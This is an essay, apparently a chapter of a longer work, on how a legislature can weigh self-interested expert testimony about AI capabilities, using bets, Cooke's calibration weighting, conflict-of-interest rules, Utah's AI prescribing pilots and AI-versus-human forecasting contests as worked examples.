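Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu set much more precise terms for their 2025 bet on whether AI could match papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI would have to produce number theory papers that match the quality of papers published in 2025, without detailed human guidance and with at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge.

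People still found gaps. When someone asked whether one paper would be enough, Litt said the AI had to be able to do it repeatedly, but that a single feat such as proving the Riemann hypothesis on its own should count. He also wasn't sure what to do if models wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not others, and said he would lean toward Besiroglu if the result was unclear.

The models did turn out to be patchy. Litt told Be Giant that he had imagined an AI capable of one *Annals* paper would be capable of any, and that this was "definitely not true". He still conceded the bet in August 2026, days after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced new results on several long-standing problems, even though the *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-generated paper. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the example he had given. A strict judge could still ask how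 much guidance the models had, since Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, credits a human mathematician along with the AI, but the answer wouldn't affect the bet because Litt has already conceded.

The bet was useful partly because it put a number on Litt's confidence. The stakes he accepted implied that he was at least 75% sure of winning. Marginal Revolution quotes his admission that he had misjudged even existing models, and that this showed more in the "mood" of his comments, which nobody can score, than in their content.

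The odds a person accepts show only their minimum confidence, though, so Litt might have been 76% or 99% sure. Small bets may also reveal little about a person's beliefs, because a vendor could write off a lost $1,000 bet as advertising. An accountant who fears the agent will succeed could even bet that it will, so that the winnings would offset some of her lost fees. And people who bet in public are usually more confident than their colleagues.

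Litt behaved well as the judge of his own bet, but a committee shouldn't count on that. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* describes a $1,000 bet with a safer design. Both sides accepted three judges in advance. The judges will review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026 and decide for each whether an AI agent did most of the research after receiving a single high-level goal. Because they will review 20 papers, neither side can win by pointing to one impressive paper or one failure.

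### Weight experts by what they get right

The committee may not be able to wait years for a bet to end. The risk researcher Roger Cooke developed a way to test experts the same day, using *seed questions*, whose answers the staff know and the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a best estimate and a range. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, used seed questions about past changes in food prices.

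*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains the two scores that determine an expert's weight. Calibration measures whether the true answers fall inside her ranges as often as she said they would. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, so she can't do well by answering "between 0% and 100%" every time. Cooke's method multiplies the two scores and gives no weight to an expert whose calibration is too poor.

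Suppose an accountant gives ten ranges and says she is 90% sure of each, but only four contain the right answer. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries, so the weight given to her testimony would be close to zero. A colleague whose ranges contained nine of the ten answers would get far more weight, regardless of their job titles.

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared this method with a simple average of all the experts and with the best expert alone. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's method beat the simple average in 44 of 45 cases and was the best of the three in 27. But the test favored Cooke's method, because Cooke and Goossens judged the results by the method's own formula and on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights.

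Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a fairer test in 2017, using some seed questions to set the weights and others to score the results. The weighted answers still did better overall in 26 of 33 studies. They were less well calibrated than the simple averages but made up for it with narrower ranges. Cooke has an interest in his method's success, so it helps that others have tested it too. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied the method to groups of AI models and found that its advantage was clearest when the group included unreliable models. When all the models were strong, a simple majority vote was competitive.

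The staff should choose seed questions that don't all depend on the same fact. Ten questions about one agent's error rate may amount to only two or three independent tests. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this problem.

Cooke's method is better at detecting ignorance than self-interest. An accountant can answer questions about last year's tax penalties honestly and then slant her forecast about the agent, because only the forecast affects the bill. Some of the seed questions should therefore have answers she won't like, such as the agent's scores in unpublished tests. If the true scores are repeatedly above her ranges, she is underrating the agent, and the staff can correct for that without knowing why.

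### Let the opponents design the test

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and say beforehand what each possible result would mean. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they planned new experiments and traced much of the conflict to differences in the instructions they had given participants. Erez only told people what their assigned goal was, while Latham also gave them reasons for it, so their results could differ without either researcher being biased or incompetent.

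The accountant and the product manager could do the same. They should start by looking for a test on which they expect different results. If both think the agent will get the arithmetic right on 98 returns out of 100, testing its arithmetic wouldn't settle their disagreement. But suppose that on 100 returns with an undeclared loan between partners, the accountant expects the agent to notice fewer than 20 of the loans and the product manager expects it to notice more than 60. They agree on which returns to use, and each writes down what they will tell the committee if the agent finds 10, 40 or 70. If it finds 40, both predictions were wrong, and both people have already said what they would concede.

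Either witness might stall, since delay helps whoever is happy with the current law. The committee should set a deadline and have its own staff run the test if the witnesses can't agree by then. If a witness can't name any result that would change her mind, her testimony has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

### Ask experts to predict their peers' answers

Some questions have no answer that anyone can check soon. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computers capable of subjective experience might exist. They also asked the experts to forecast one another's answers, and could score those forecasts as soon as the survey closed.

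Asking witnesses to predict their colleagues' answers could help when they have a stake in the outcome. The staff might ask the accountant, "Of 100 accountants who have used an agent, how many would say in confidence that it handles payroll filings as well as they do?" She may find it easier to say "about 40" than to praise the agent herself, and a confidential poll could check her answer within weeks. But the question tests how well she knows other accountants' opinions, so she could answer it accurately even if the whole profession shared the same mistaken view of the agent.

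The answers are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose "rapid", but the Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

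Critics pointed out in November that the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. One expert may be sure that the panel will split, with 23% choosing "rapid". Another may think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody chooses it, and that otherwise nobody will. Both could answer 23%, though only the second thinks a clear case of rapid progress is possible. A co-author of the report defended the question, saying it let the Institute reward accuracy on something with no official answer. By early December the Institute had reworded its report to describe a predicted share of panelists.

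The critics were right about the wording, but the question can be fixed. The Institute could also have asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would choose "rapid".

Some also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, since in it AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The author replied that "best match" also covered slower progress. Still, a person who expected almost no progress had to choose the same option as one who expected quite a lot.

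### Ask interested witnesses for things others can test

The accountant's forecast may be the least useful thing she can give the committee. She knows which returns go wrong, which mistakes cost the most, and what work she does for clients without listing it on an invoice. The staff could ask her for thirty anonymized cases in which something the client hadn't mentioned changed the tax. Her interest would then help, because it gives her a reason to look for cases the agent will get wrong, and the staff can test the agent on them without trusting her.

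They do have to find out how common such cases are. Suppose the tax agency checks a random sample and finds that such cases make up 5% of returns. If the agent gets 60% of them wrong and 4% of ordinary returns wrong, its overall error rate is 6.8%. The accountant could truthfully have given the committee the 60% figure, and the product manager the 4% figure. The staff should then give the same returns to licensed accountants for comparison, because accountants make mistakes too.

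The staff should make a similar request of the product manager. He can supply customer complaints, the cases in which his engineers had to step in, and the kinds of return the agent refuses. The accountant can help the staff decide which of those failures matter, since one missed form with a $40,000 penalty can do more harm than a hundred $50 mistakes.

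## Design a panel and a decision rule

Somebody still has to weigh the forecasts, test results and complaints and recommend a vote. Suppose the committee appoints a panel of seven to do this for the tax bill. The committee has to decide what experts with a stake in the answer may do on the panel. Organizations usually start by asking everyone to disclose their interests, a step included in virtually all conflict-of-interest policies, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*.

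### Disclosure can make advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of jars of coins, with advice from others who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more biased advice than those who didn't, and listeners still didn't discount it enough. The advisers seem to have felt entitled to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. They also had a strategic reason to exaggerate, because they expected listeners to discount their advice.

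For example, suppose the product manager privately thinks his agent gets 80% of returns right. If he doesn't disclose his stock options, he claims 85%, and the legislators believe 83%. If he discloses them, he claims 92%, and the legislators take off 5 points and believe 87%. The disclosure makes them discount his claim more, but their estimate ends up further from the 80% he believes.

Results from other experiments differ on how often this happens. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the harm in some experiments. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, and a legislator listening to a sincere accountant would get no such clue. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy's study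 of advisers with reputations to protect, found that mandatory disclosure could still make the problem worse, and might be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A lobbyist who returns every session has a reputation to protect only if somebody checks what he said last time.

The staff still need disclosures to fill in the interest ledger and choose the panel. They can limit the damage by collecting each witness's estimates in writing before asking about interests. They can also present a biased estimate next to an unbiased one. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a later experiment in which this helped listeners discount the bias better.

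People often leave interests out, too. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) compared the disclosures in 45 Danish guidelines on drug treatment with Denmark's public list of doctors who work with drug companies. Of the guidelines' 254 authors, 135 (53%) had such ties, but only one guideline listed any. American guidelines include more disclosures. Perhaps nobody had asked most of the Danish authors about their ties, since none of the medical societies' instruction manuals had a policy on conflicts.

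The Danish list leaves out what doctors earn by treating patients. A form copied from it would cover payments the accountant receives from software companies but not the fees she stands to lose, so the staff's form should cover both.

### Four ways to use interested experts

Bindslev and colleagues would exclude authors with conflicts of interest or minimize their influence. They reject the objection that this wastes expertise, arguing that doctors can choose not to advise or speak for drug companies and that such work serves no academic purpose. This is a good argument about interests that people can give up without losing expertise. An accountant can sell her software shares and know just as much about tax, but if she stopped preparing returns, her knowledge would soon be out of date.

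The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, allowed for this in its 2011 standards for treatment guidelines. It wanted panels without conflicts of interest where possible, but accepted that some would need specialists who earn much of their income from the services under review. It said these members should be a minority and should not chair the panel. The Guidelines International Network's 2015 principles are stricter about voting. They allow experts with conflicts to discuss particular topics, but say nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation.

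In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the maker of the drug under review had about 1.5 times the usual odds of voting in its favor. Those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the usual odds. Members with ties to its competitors as well showed no such bias. Their interests may have canceled out, or they may have been prominent experts who didn't depend on any one company.

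Excluding these members might rarely change a verdict, though. For a 2006 article in *JAMA*, Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 FDA committee meetings and recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts. Support for the drugs usually fell, but no majority changed sides. Lurie worked for a consumer group that often criticizes the drug industry, so this finding went against his employer's leaning. But a recount can't remove the effect of what conflicted members said before the vote.

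Here is how four arrangements would work for the tax bill.

| Arrangement | Who votes | What the panel loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Seven people with no stake, who work without the interested experts | Knowledge of which returns go wrong and which test results look suspicious |
| Recusal | The neutral members, after accountants and vendors have joined the discussion and left | The experts' judgment of how much each problem matters |
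| Balance | Two accountants, two vendors and three neutral members | Facts that both sides would rather hide |
| Neutral panel that questions experts | Seven people with no stake | Answers to questions that the panel doesn't know to ask |

Balancing a panel between two interested sides protects it only where their interests conflict. If the state offered to prepare simple tax returns for free, accountants and software companies would both lose customers, so neither has a reason to mention that option. And if the four interested members vote for their own sides, their votes cancel out and the three neutral members decide. Those three could have heard the same arguments without giving the other four a vote.

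Recusal keeps more knowledge, but a colleague who has spent six meetings with the panel can influence it without voting. The fourth arrangement is the best of these for the tax bill. The 1981 task force on cockpit crews worked this way, with outsiders in charge and interested parties at the hearings. The panel can let each side write questions for the other, to bring up what the panel doesn't know to ask. It should also show both sides its draft report and publish their corrections with its replies.

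### When doctors testify about nurse practitioners

Legislatures have heard similar testimony about cheaper human substitutes. Nurse practitioners are nurses with graduate training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. More than half of American states let them practice without a doctor's supervision, a policy the American Medical Association (AMA) has long opposed. For a 2013 article in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, Karen Donelan and colleagues asked both professions whether doctors provide a better examination and consultation than nurse practitioners during the same type of primary care visit. They found that 66% of doctors agreed and 75% of nurse practitioners disagreed.

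Researchers have tested this by comparing patients' health. A trial published in 2000 by Mary Mundinger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,316 patients to doctors or to nurse practitioners with the same authority. Six months later, the two groups' health did not differ significantly. Mundinger was dean of a nursing school, but random assignment makes the result much harder to attribute to her interest. A 2018 Cochrane review of 18 randomized trials of nurses doing doctors' work in primary care concluded that patients' health was probably similar or better under nurses.

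The evidence for doctors is stronger in emergency care. *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), by David Chan and Yiqun Chen, compared doctors with nurse practitioners in emergency departments for American veterans. Patients of nurse practitioners stayed about 11% longer and had about 20% more preventable hospitalizations. Chan is a doctor, but the comparison relied on how many nurse practitioners happened to be on duty, which he couldn't influence. Even so, if you picked one person at random from each profession, the nurse practitioner would do better 38% of the time.

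A legislature that dismissed the doctors as self-interested would have been roughly right about routine visits and perhaps wrong about emergencies. If it had deferred to them, patients would have paid more for primary care without becoming healthier. The tax committee should likewise collect separate results for a café with one owner and a partnership with undeclared loans, because it should expect the answers to differ.

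A profession's self-interest does more damage when its members can make the rules. North Carolina's dental board had eight seats, six of them held by practicing dentists whom other dentists elected. After competitors without dental licenses began offering low-cost teeth whitening, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the competitors and others to stop.

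In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the board wasn't automatically immune from antitrust law. A board controlled by people active in the market it regulates can be immune only if the state actively supervises it. The Court didn't decide whether teeth whitening by people without dental licenses was safe, and the dentists could have been right that it was dangerous. A state can still ask dentists about the danger, but someone without a dental practice should review any order that shuts down dentists' competitors.

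### Utah's staged trials

After witnesses have explained what could go wrong, a legislature may learn more by letting the AI do the work under supervision. In October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne without an office visit. Patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the AI chooses from eight creams and other topical treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages.

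| Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every prescription after the AI issues it |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes the final check as a weekly sample. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with doctors, no serious side effects and the state's written approval.

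A hundred patients can reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If none of them has a serious side effect, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If none of 500 patients has one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. On the first 100 prescriptions, the agreement rule would work fairly well at rejecting an AI that doctors would agree with only 90% of the time in the long run, which would have about a 6% chance of passing. But the rule would also fail an AI with a long-run agreement rate of exactly 95% more than a third of the time.

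Checking a sample later protects patients less. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong. A doctor who checks 100 at random will miss all ten about 35% of the time. That risk may be acceptable for a cream that causes dry skin, but not for a drug that can stop a patient's breathing.

### Who objected, and to what

Most of the published objections concern an earlier Utah pilot, which began in January 2026 and uses an AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it. They warned that patients who don't see a doctor could stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years" (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). They also complained that nobody had consulted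 the board before the launch (News From The States).

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, and answered a remark about financial motives by saying the state had no interest in any company's finances. The first reply addresses the pilot's opening stage but not the later stages that worried the board. The second is fair about money, but the legislature created the state's AI office to run pilots like this one, so a failed pilot would embarrass the office.

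John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk "any time clinical decisions are made without appropriate physician oversight". The AMA has made much the same argument against nurse practitioners, so it would probably have said this however well the AI worked. The American College of Physicians opposed letting the AI work autonomously "unless and until" independent evidence showed it to be safe and effective, among other conditions. That objection is more useful because we know what evidence would answer it.

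Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no prescribing fees to lose, supported the board. It warned that busy doctors might approve whatever the AI recommended and that there was little independent evidence of safety in real use. This adds some support for the board's position, but less than a separate investigation would, because Public Citizen relied partly on the same published criticisms.

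Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised a different objection to the acne pilot. She told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the AI is a medical device that needs FDA review. The pilot can't resolve that question, however many prescriptions succeed, so the state should settle it separately with federal regulators.

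The board's complaint about consultation may have had some effect. The director of Utah's AI office said board members helped develop the acne pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

### What the renewal pilot found

In January, Doctronic said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew a prescription in the pilot's first five months. These are different tasks, so the AI didn't necessarily get worse, but the 99% figure was a poor guide to the pilot's results.

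The figure rises to 97% if we count every renewal that either the first or a second doctor approved. But a second doctor reviewed only the disagreements, so 91% is the better figure. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

Doctors thought that 69% of the AI's referrals to them were appropriate, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (2026). But doctors were checking the AI's decisions during this stage and could stop its mistakes, so the safety record is evidence about the AI and the doctors together, and much weaker evidence about the AI alone.

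Utah set a higher threshold for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would miss both thresholds. Before setting a threshold like this, a legislature should find out how often two doctors agree, because if they agree on only 93% of cases, even an excellent AI could fail.

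A staged trial suits work in which mistakes appear quickly and a person can catch them before they do much harm. A person can catch mistakes in a tax return in time, but they don't appear quickly, because an audit notice may take two years to arrive. The committee could have state auditors review the agent's first 500 returns before filing, along with a sample prepared by accountants, without knowing which returns the agent prepared.

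### How sure does the committee need to be?

Even with a perfectly calibrated estimate, the right vote depends on how much each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose that over five years, letting an unfit agent work without review would cost taxpayers $30 million in penalties and repairs, while blocking a fit agent would cost them $10 million in unnecessary fees. The table shows the loss from each decision.

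| | The agent is fit | The agent is unfit |
|---|---|---|
| Permit it | $0 | $30 million |
| Block it | $10 million | $0 |

If the legislators think there is a 75% chance that the agent is fit, both choices have an expected loss of $7.5 million. They should therefore permit it only if they are more than 75% sure. In general, the required probability is the loss from wrongly permitting divided by the sum of the losses from wrongly permitting and wrongly forbidding. If the two losses were equal, it would be 50%. If the loss from wrongly permitting were 19 times as large, as it might be for a machine that sedates patients, it would be 95%.

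Discounting a witness's testimony for self-interest changes the legislators' estimate but not this threshold. Suppose they are 70% sure that the agent is fit, and then the accountant says it isn't. If they take her denial at full value, with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, their estimate falls to 34%. If they discount the ratio to 1.58, it falls to 60%. Both estimates are below the threshold, so they should block the agent either way and don't need to argue about her motives. If the threshold were 50%, they should block the agent without the discount and approve it with the discount.

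Keeping the two steps separate also prevents double counting. A legislator who fears the $30 million loss may be tempted to believe the vendor less, but the threshold already accounts for that loss. Witnesses will try to influence the cost estimates as well. The accountant will describe the worst penalty she has ever seen, and the product manager will describe a café owner who can't afford an accountant. The staff should estimate the costs from tax records and survey data, and the legislators should decide how to weigh losses that fall on different people.

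The same table can show whether a trial is worth its cost. At 60%, the expected loss is $6 million from blocking the agent now and $12 million from permitting it. Suppose a year-long trial costs $1 million and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and delaying a fit agent for that year costs another $2 million. The trial's expected loss is then $4 million, including the risk of a wrong answer, so the trial is the best choice.

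If the legislators were already 98% sure that the agent was fit, they should skip the trial. A failed trial would lower their estimate only to about 84%, which is still above the threshold, so they would permit the agent either way.

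## Work a full case: forecasters judging AI forecasters

Professional forecasters are in much the same position as the accountant. They sell a skill that AI may now have, and they know more about that skill than almost anyone else. But we can score their forecasts against events within months, so we can apply the whole procedure to their testimony and then check the answer.

Suppose a state budget office must decide in late February 2026 whether to renew its contract with a firm of human forecasters, who estimate the chance of events such as a recession or an interest rate cut. AI companies offer the same service for much less.

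### What "AI can't match top forecasters" means

The statement combines at least three claims: that AI is less accurate today, that it won't catch up soon, and that a person can still improve an AI's forecast. A contest on questions with still-unknown answers can settle the first. The second is itself a forecast. To test the third, researchers would have to compare AI's forecasts with and without a person's changes.

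The staff also have to define "AI", which could mean one model with a simple prompt, a *bot* (a program that searches for news, runs models several times and combines their answers), or a team of bots. "Top forecasters" could likewise mean one superforecaster or a group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of its members' own forecasts.

### Who gains from each answer

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, and several start-ups sell AI forecasts. The two organizations that run the main comparisons also have interests. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on future events and compares them with superforecasters. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs contests between bots and its "Pros", forecasters it selects for their track records. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*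 (Wilson, 2026) appears on a site that also lists Pro Forecasters among the services Metaculus offers.

| Witness | Reasons to say AI forecasts well | Reasons to say AI forecasts badly |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | It uses AI in its own work | It sells human forecasts |
| AI forecasting start-ups | Customers and investors | A firm that trades on its forecasts doesn't want rivals to copy it |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A close race attracts attention and entrants | It relies on superforecasters for its surveys |
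| Metaculus | Its bot contests matter more if bots are good | It offers its Pros' services |

Interests can also change. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, thought the best AI models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. He also discloses that he has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so this doesn't look like an admission against interest. The evidence had changed too, and he may simply have followed it, but his new opinion deserves the usual discount for an expert with a stake in the answer.

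The start-ups' boldest claims are about money. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander relays a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. Someone making only fair bets would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that by luck, so the result would be impressive if an auditor confirmed it. But a trader can also profit by reacting faster than others, without forecasting any better. The claim may also be unrepresentative, because founders whose AIs lost money have little reason to tell a blogger.

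### The February 2026 panel

On February 23, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published the fifth wave of its LEAP survey. Panelists predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post, the Institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group".

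Superforecasters gave the earliest date, whereas we would expect the latest if they had answered to protect their work. Their early date may reflect an expectation of faster progress in general rather than unusual candor about their own jobs. A few months later, they also gave the Institute an earlier date than the experts did for AI handling long software tasks.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the word "bullish". The blog post mentioned only that the significance of beating the benchmark was "debated", while the full report explained why. Superforecasters were among those who gave the reasons:

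- The human scores came from a single round in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions.
- Many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where access to data can matter more than judgment.
- Several AI systems enter every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. If each of 50 entrants independently had a 2% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

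Good Judgment is right that beating this benchmark is different from forecasting as well as people. A superforecaster who thinks the benchmark favors AI concedes little by predicting an early AI win. But "most bullish" was accurate for the question the panel answered. Good Judgment also quotes a superforecaster who thought the benchmark was a high bar and the last improvements would be "brutally hard" for AI. Good Judgment had a commercial reason to complain about the summary, but anyone can check the complaint by comparing the two texts.

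### An estimate for February 2026

The budget office needs a claim it can check against events, such as "During 2026, a team of the best bots will finish a Metaculus season within 5 points per question of a team of Pros." On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), where each probability is the one given to the actual outcome. If the Pros gave that outcome 50%, bots that trail by 5 points gave it about 48%, and bots that trail by 20 gave it about 41%.

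Because we now know how this turned out, the starting belief should come from evidence that was public in February. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend on ForecastBench and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. That suggests a chance of about 50%. Metaculus' results were much less favorable to AI. The Pros had led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, then by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0. According to Metaculus, the newest result appeared in October 2025, under a title describing the Pros as maintaining a "clear lead". A starting belief of 40% is a compromise between the two sources, though someone else could defend 25%.

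Individual opinions differed too much to help. In a discussion the Institute describes, election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years, while economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

The staff then add Good Judgment's testimony. The company pointed out that superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, but anyone could check that, and the staff's starting belief already accounts for it. Its view of the future requires more trust in the company. Warren Hatch, who runs it, told The New York Times that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data is sparse and conditions are changing, and that there would still be room for humans in those cases. He gave no date, so the staff have to assume he meant "not this year".

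Suppose an honest forecaster would say "not this year" 90% of the time if the bots won't come within 5 points and 60% of the time if they will. The second figure is high because people with no stake often underestimate AI's progress, as they did in the 2022 tournament. An honest denial therefore has a ratio of only 1.5 (0.90 / 0.60). Suppose also a 50% chance that Good Judgment would say "not this year" regardless, which is higher than the starting guess of 30% because the company is defending its main product. By the formula used for the accountant, the ratio falls to about 1.19 (0.95 / 0.80), and the staff's belief falls from 40% to 36%.

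The middle column of the table repeats this with other discounts. The last column is for the case where Good Judgment can foresee AI's progress as well as the honest accountant can judge an existing agent, and so would wrongly say "not this year" only 20% of the time.

| Chance of denial regardless | Belief, if honest denials are often wrong | Belief, if honest denials are seldom wrong |
|---|---|---|
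| 0% | 31% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 21% |
| 50% | 36% | 30% |
| 80% | 38% | 36% |

In the middle column, raising the discount from 20% to 80% changes the answer by only five points. The starting belief matters much more. With a 50% chance of automatic denial, a starting belief of 25% gives 22%, and a starting belief of 50% gives 46%. The discount is important only if the staff think Good Judgment can predict the future of AI accurately.

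The decision depends even less on the discount. Suppose renewing the contract would waste $200,000 if the bots catch up, and switching would cost the office $300,000 in worse decisions if they don't. The office should switch only if it is more than 60% sure the bots will catch up. Every estimate in the table is below 40%, so it should renew whatever discount it applies.

### What happened

The bots caught up almost immediately. This table combines scores from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column expresses each average lead in terms of a yes-or-no question on which the Pros gave the right answer a 50% probability.

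| Season | Pro team's lead, in points per question | Bots' probability when the Pros gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 42% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 49.9% |

The leads in 2025 were too large to attribute to chance, but the leads in 2026 could have been due to chance. In spring, the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from a 4.9-point lead for the Pros to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. If scores varied as much as they did that season, Metaculus would need about 19,000 shared questions, rather than the 99 it used, to have an even chance of confirming a true lead of 0.26 points.

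The spring contest began on January 7, so the bots were probably close to the Pros already when the Institute published the panel's forecasts. But Metaculus didn't publish the result until September 2. An office that had read everything available in February would have relied on a contest from mid-2025. It could have learned more by giving both suppliers the same 100 questions itself. A hundred questions would be too few to detect a one-point lead, but probably enough to tell a 20-point lead from a tie.

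The 36% estimate has a Brier score of 0.41. Fully accepting Good Judgment's denial, and assuming it could foresee progress well, would have given 13% and a score of 0.76. The procedure reduced the error from the testimony, but the simple trend line on ForecastBench, at 50%, was more accurate, with a score of 0.25. One event can't show that 36% was a bad estimate, since things with a 36% chance happen more than a third of the time.

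ForecastBench results moved the same way. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Parity falls short of beating them, so the panel's dates haven't strictly been proved wrong. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* conceded that the superforecasters' median still ranked first that week, an admission against interest because the company sells AI forecasting. If AI does pull ahead soon, the superforecasters' median date of 2028 will be the closest of the three groups' medians, even though they had the most at stake.

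Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the Institute was comparing new AI with superforecasters from July 2024, who had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The Institute lists the old human scores among its caveats and planned a new round for the fall, so this objection needs no discount for self-interest. Good Judgment also said that AI hadn't equaled its superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admitted the sample was small. Outsiders can't check that claim, so it does need a discount. Finally, Good Judgment cited Metaculus' finding that Pros led "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by then, but the spring contest had already ended with a lead of 1.25.

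AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September, the first time an AI had won the contest, which is open to people and bots.

### Why the contests disagree

A bot can win the Cup in the same summer that a team of Pros narrowly beats a team of bots, because the two contests measure different things. Cup entrants compete as individuals, and the winner of a large field is usually lucky as well as good. Metaculus (2026) describes the Cup as its most popular contest for people and doesn't let bots win prizes in it. De Neufville calls such results exhibitions and thinks they can't prove that AI is equal to people.

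Comparing teams can also give a different result from comparing individuals on the same questions. In the spring contest, the two teams nearly tied, but the best bot competing alone trailed the Pros by 4.51 points. Metaculus found that nine of the ten Pros did better than every bot that spring. By summer, only four did. The Pros could read and discuss one another's forecasts, so each forecast may already have contained much of what the group knew, and combining them would then add less. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts could cancel out more errors.

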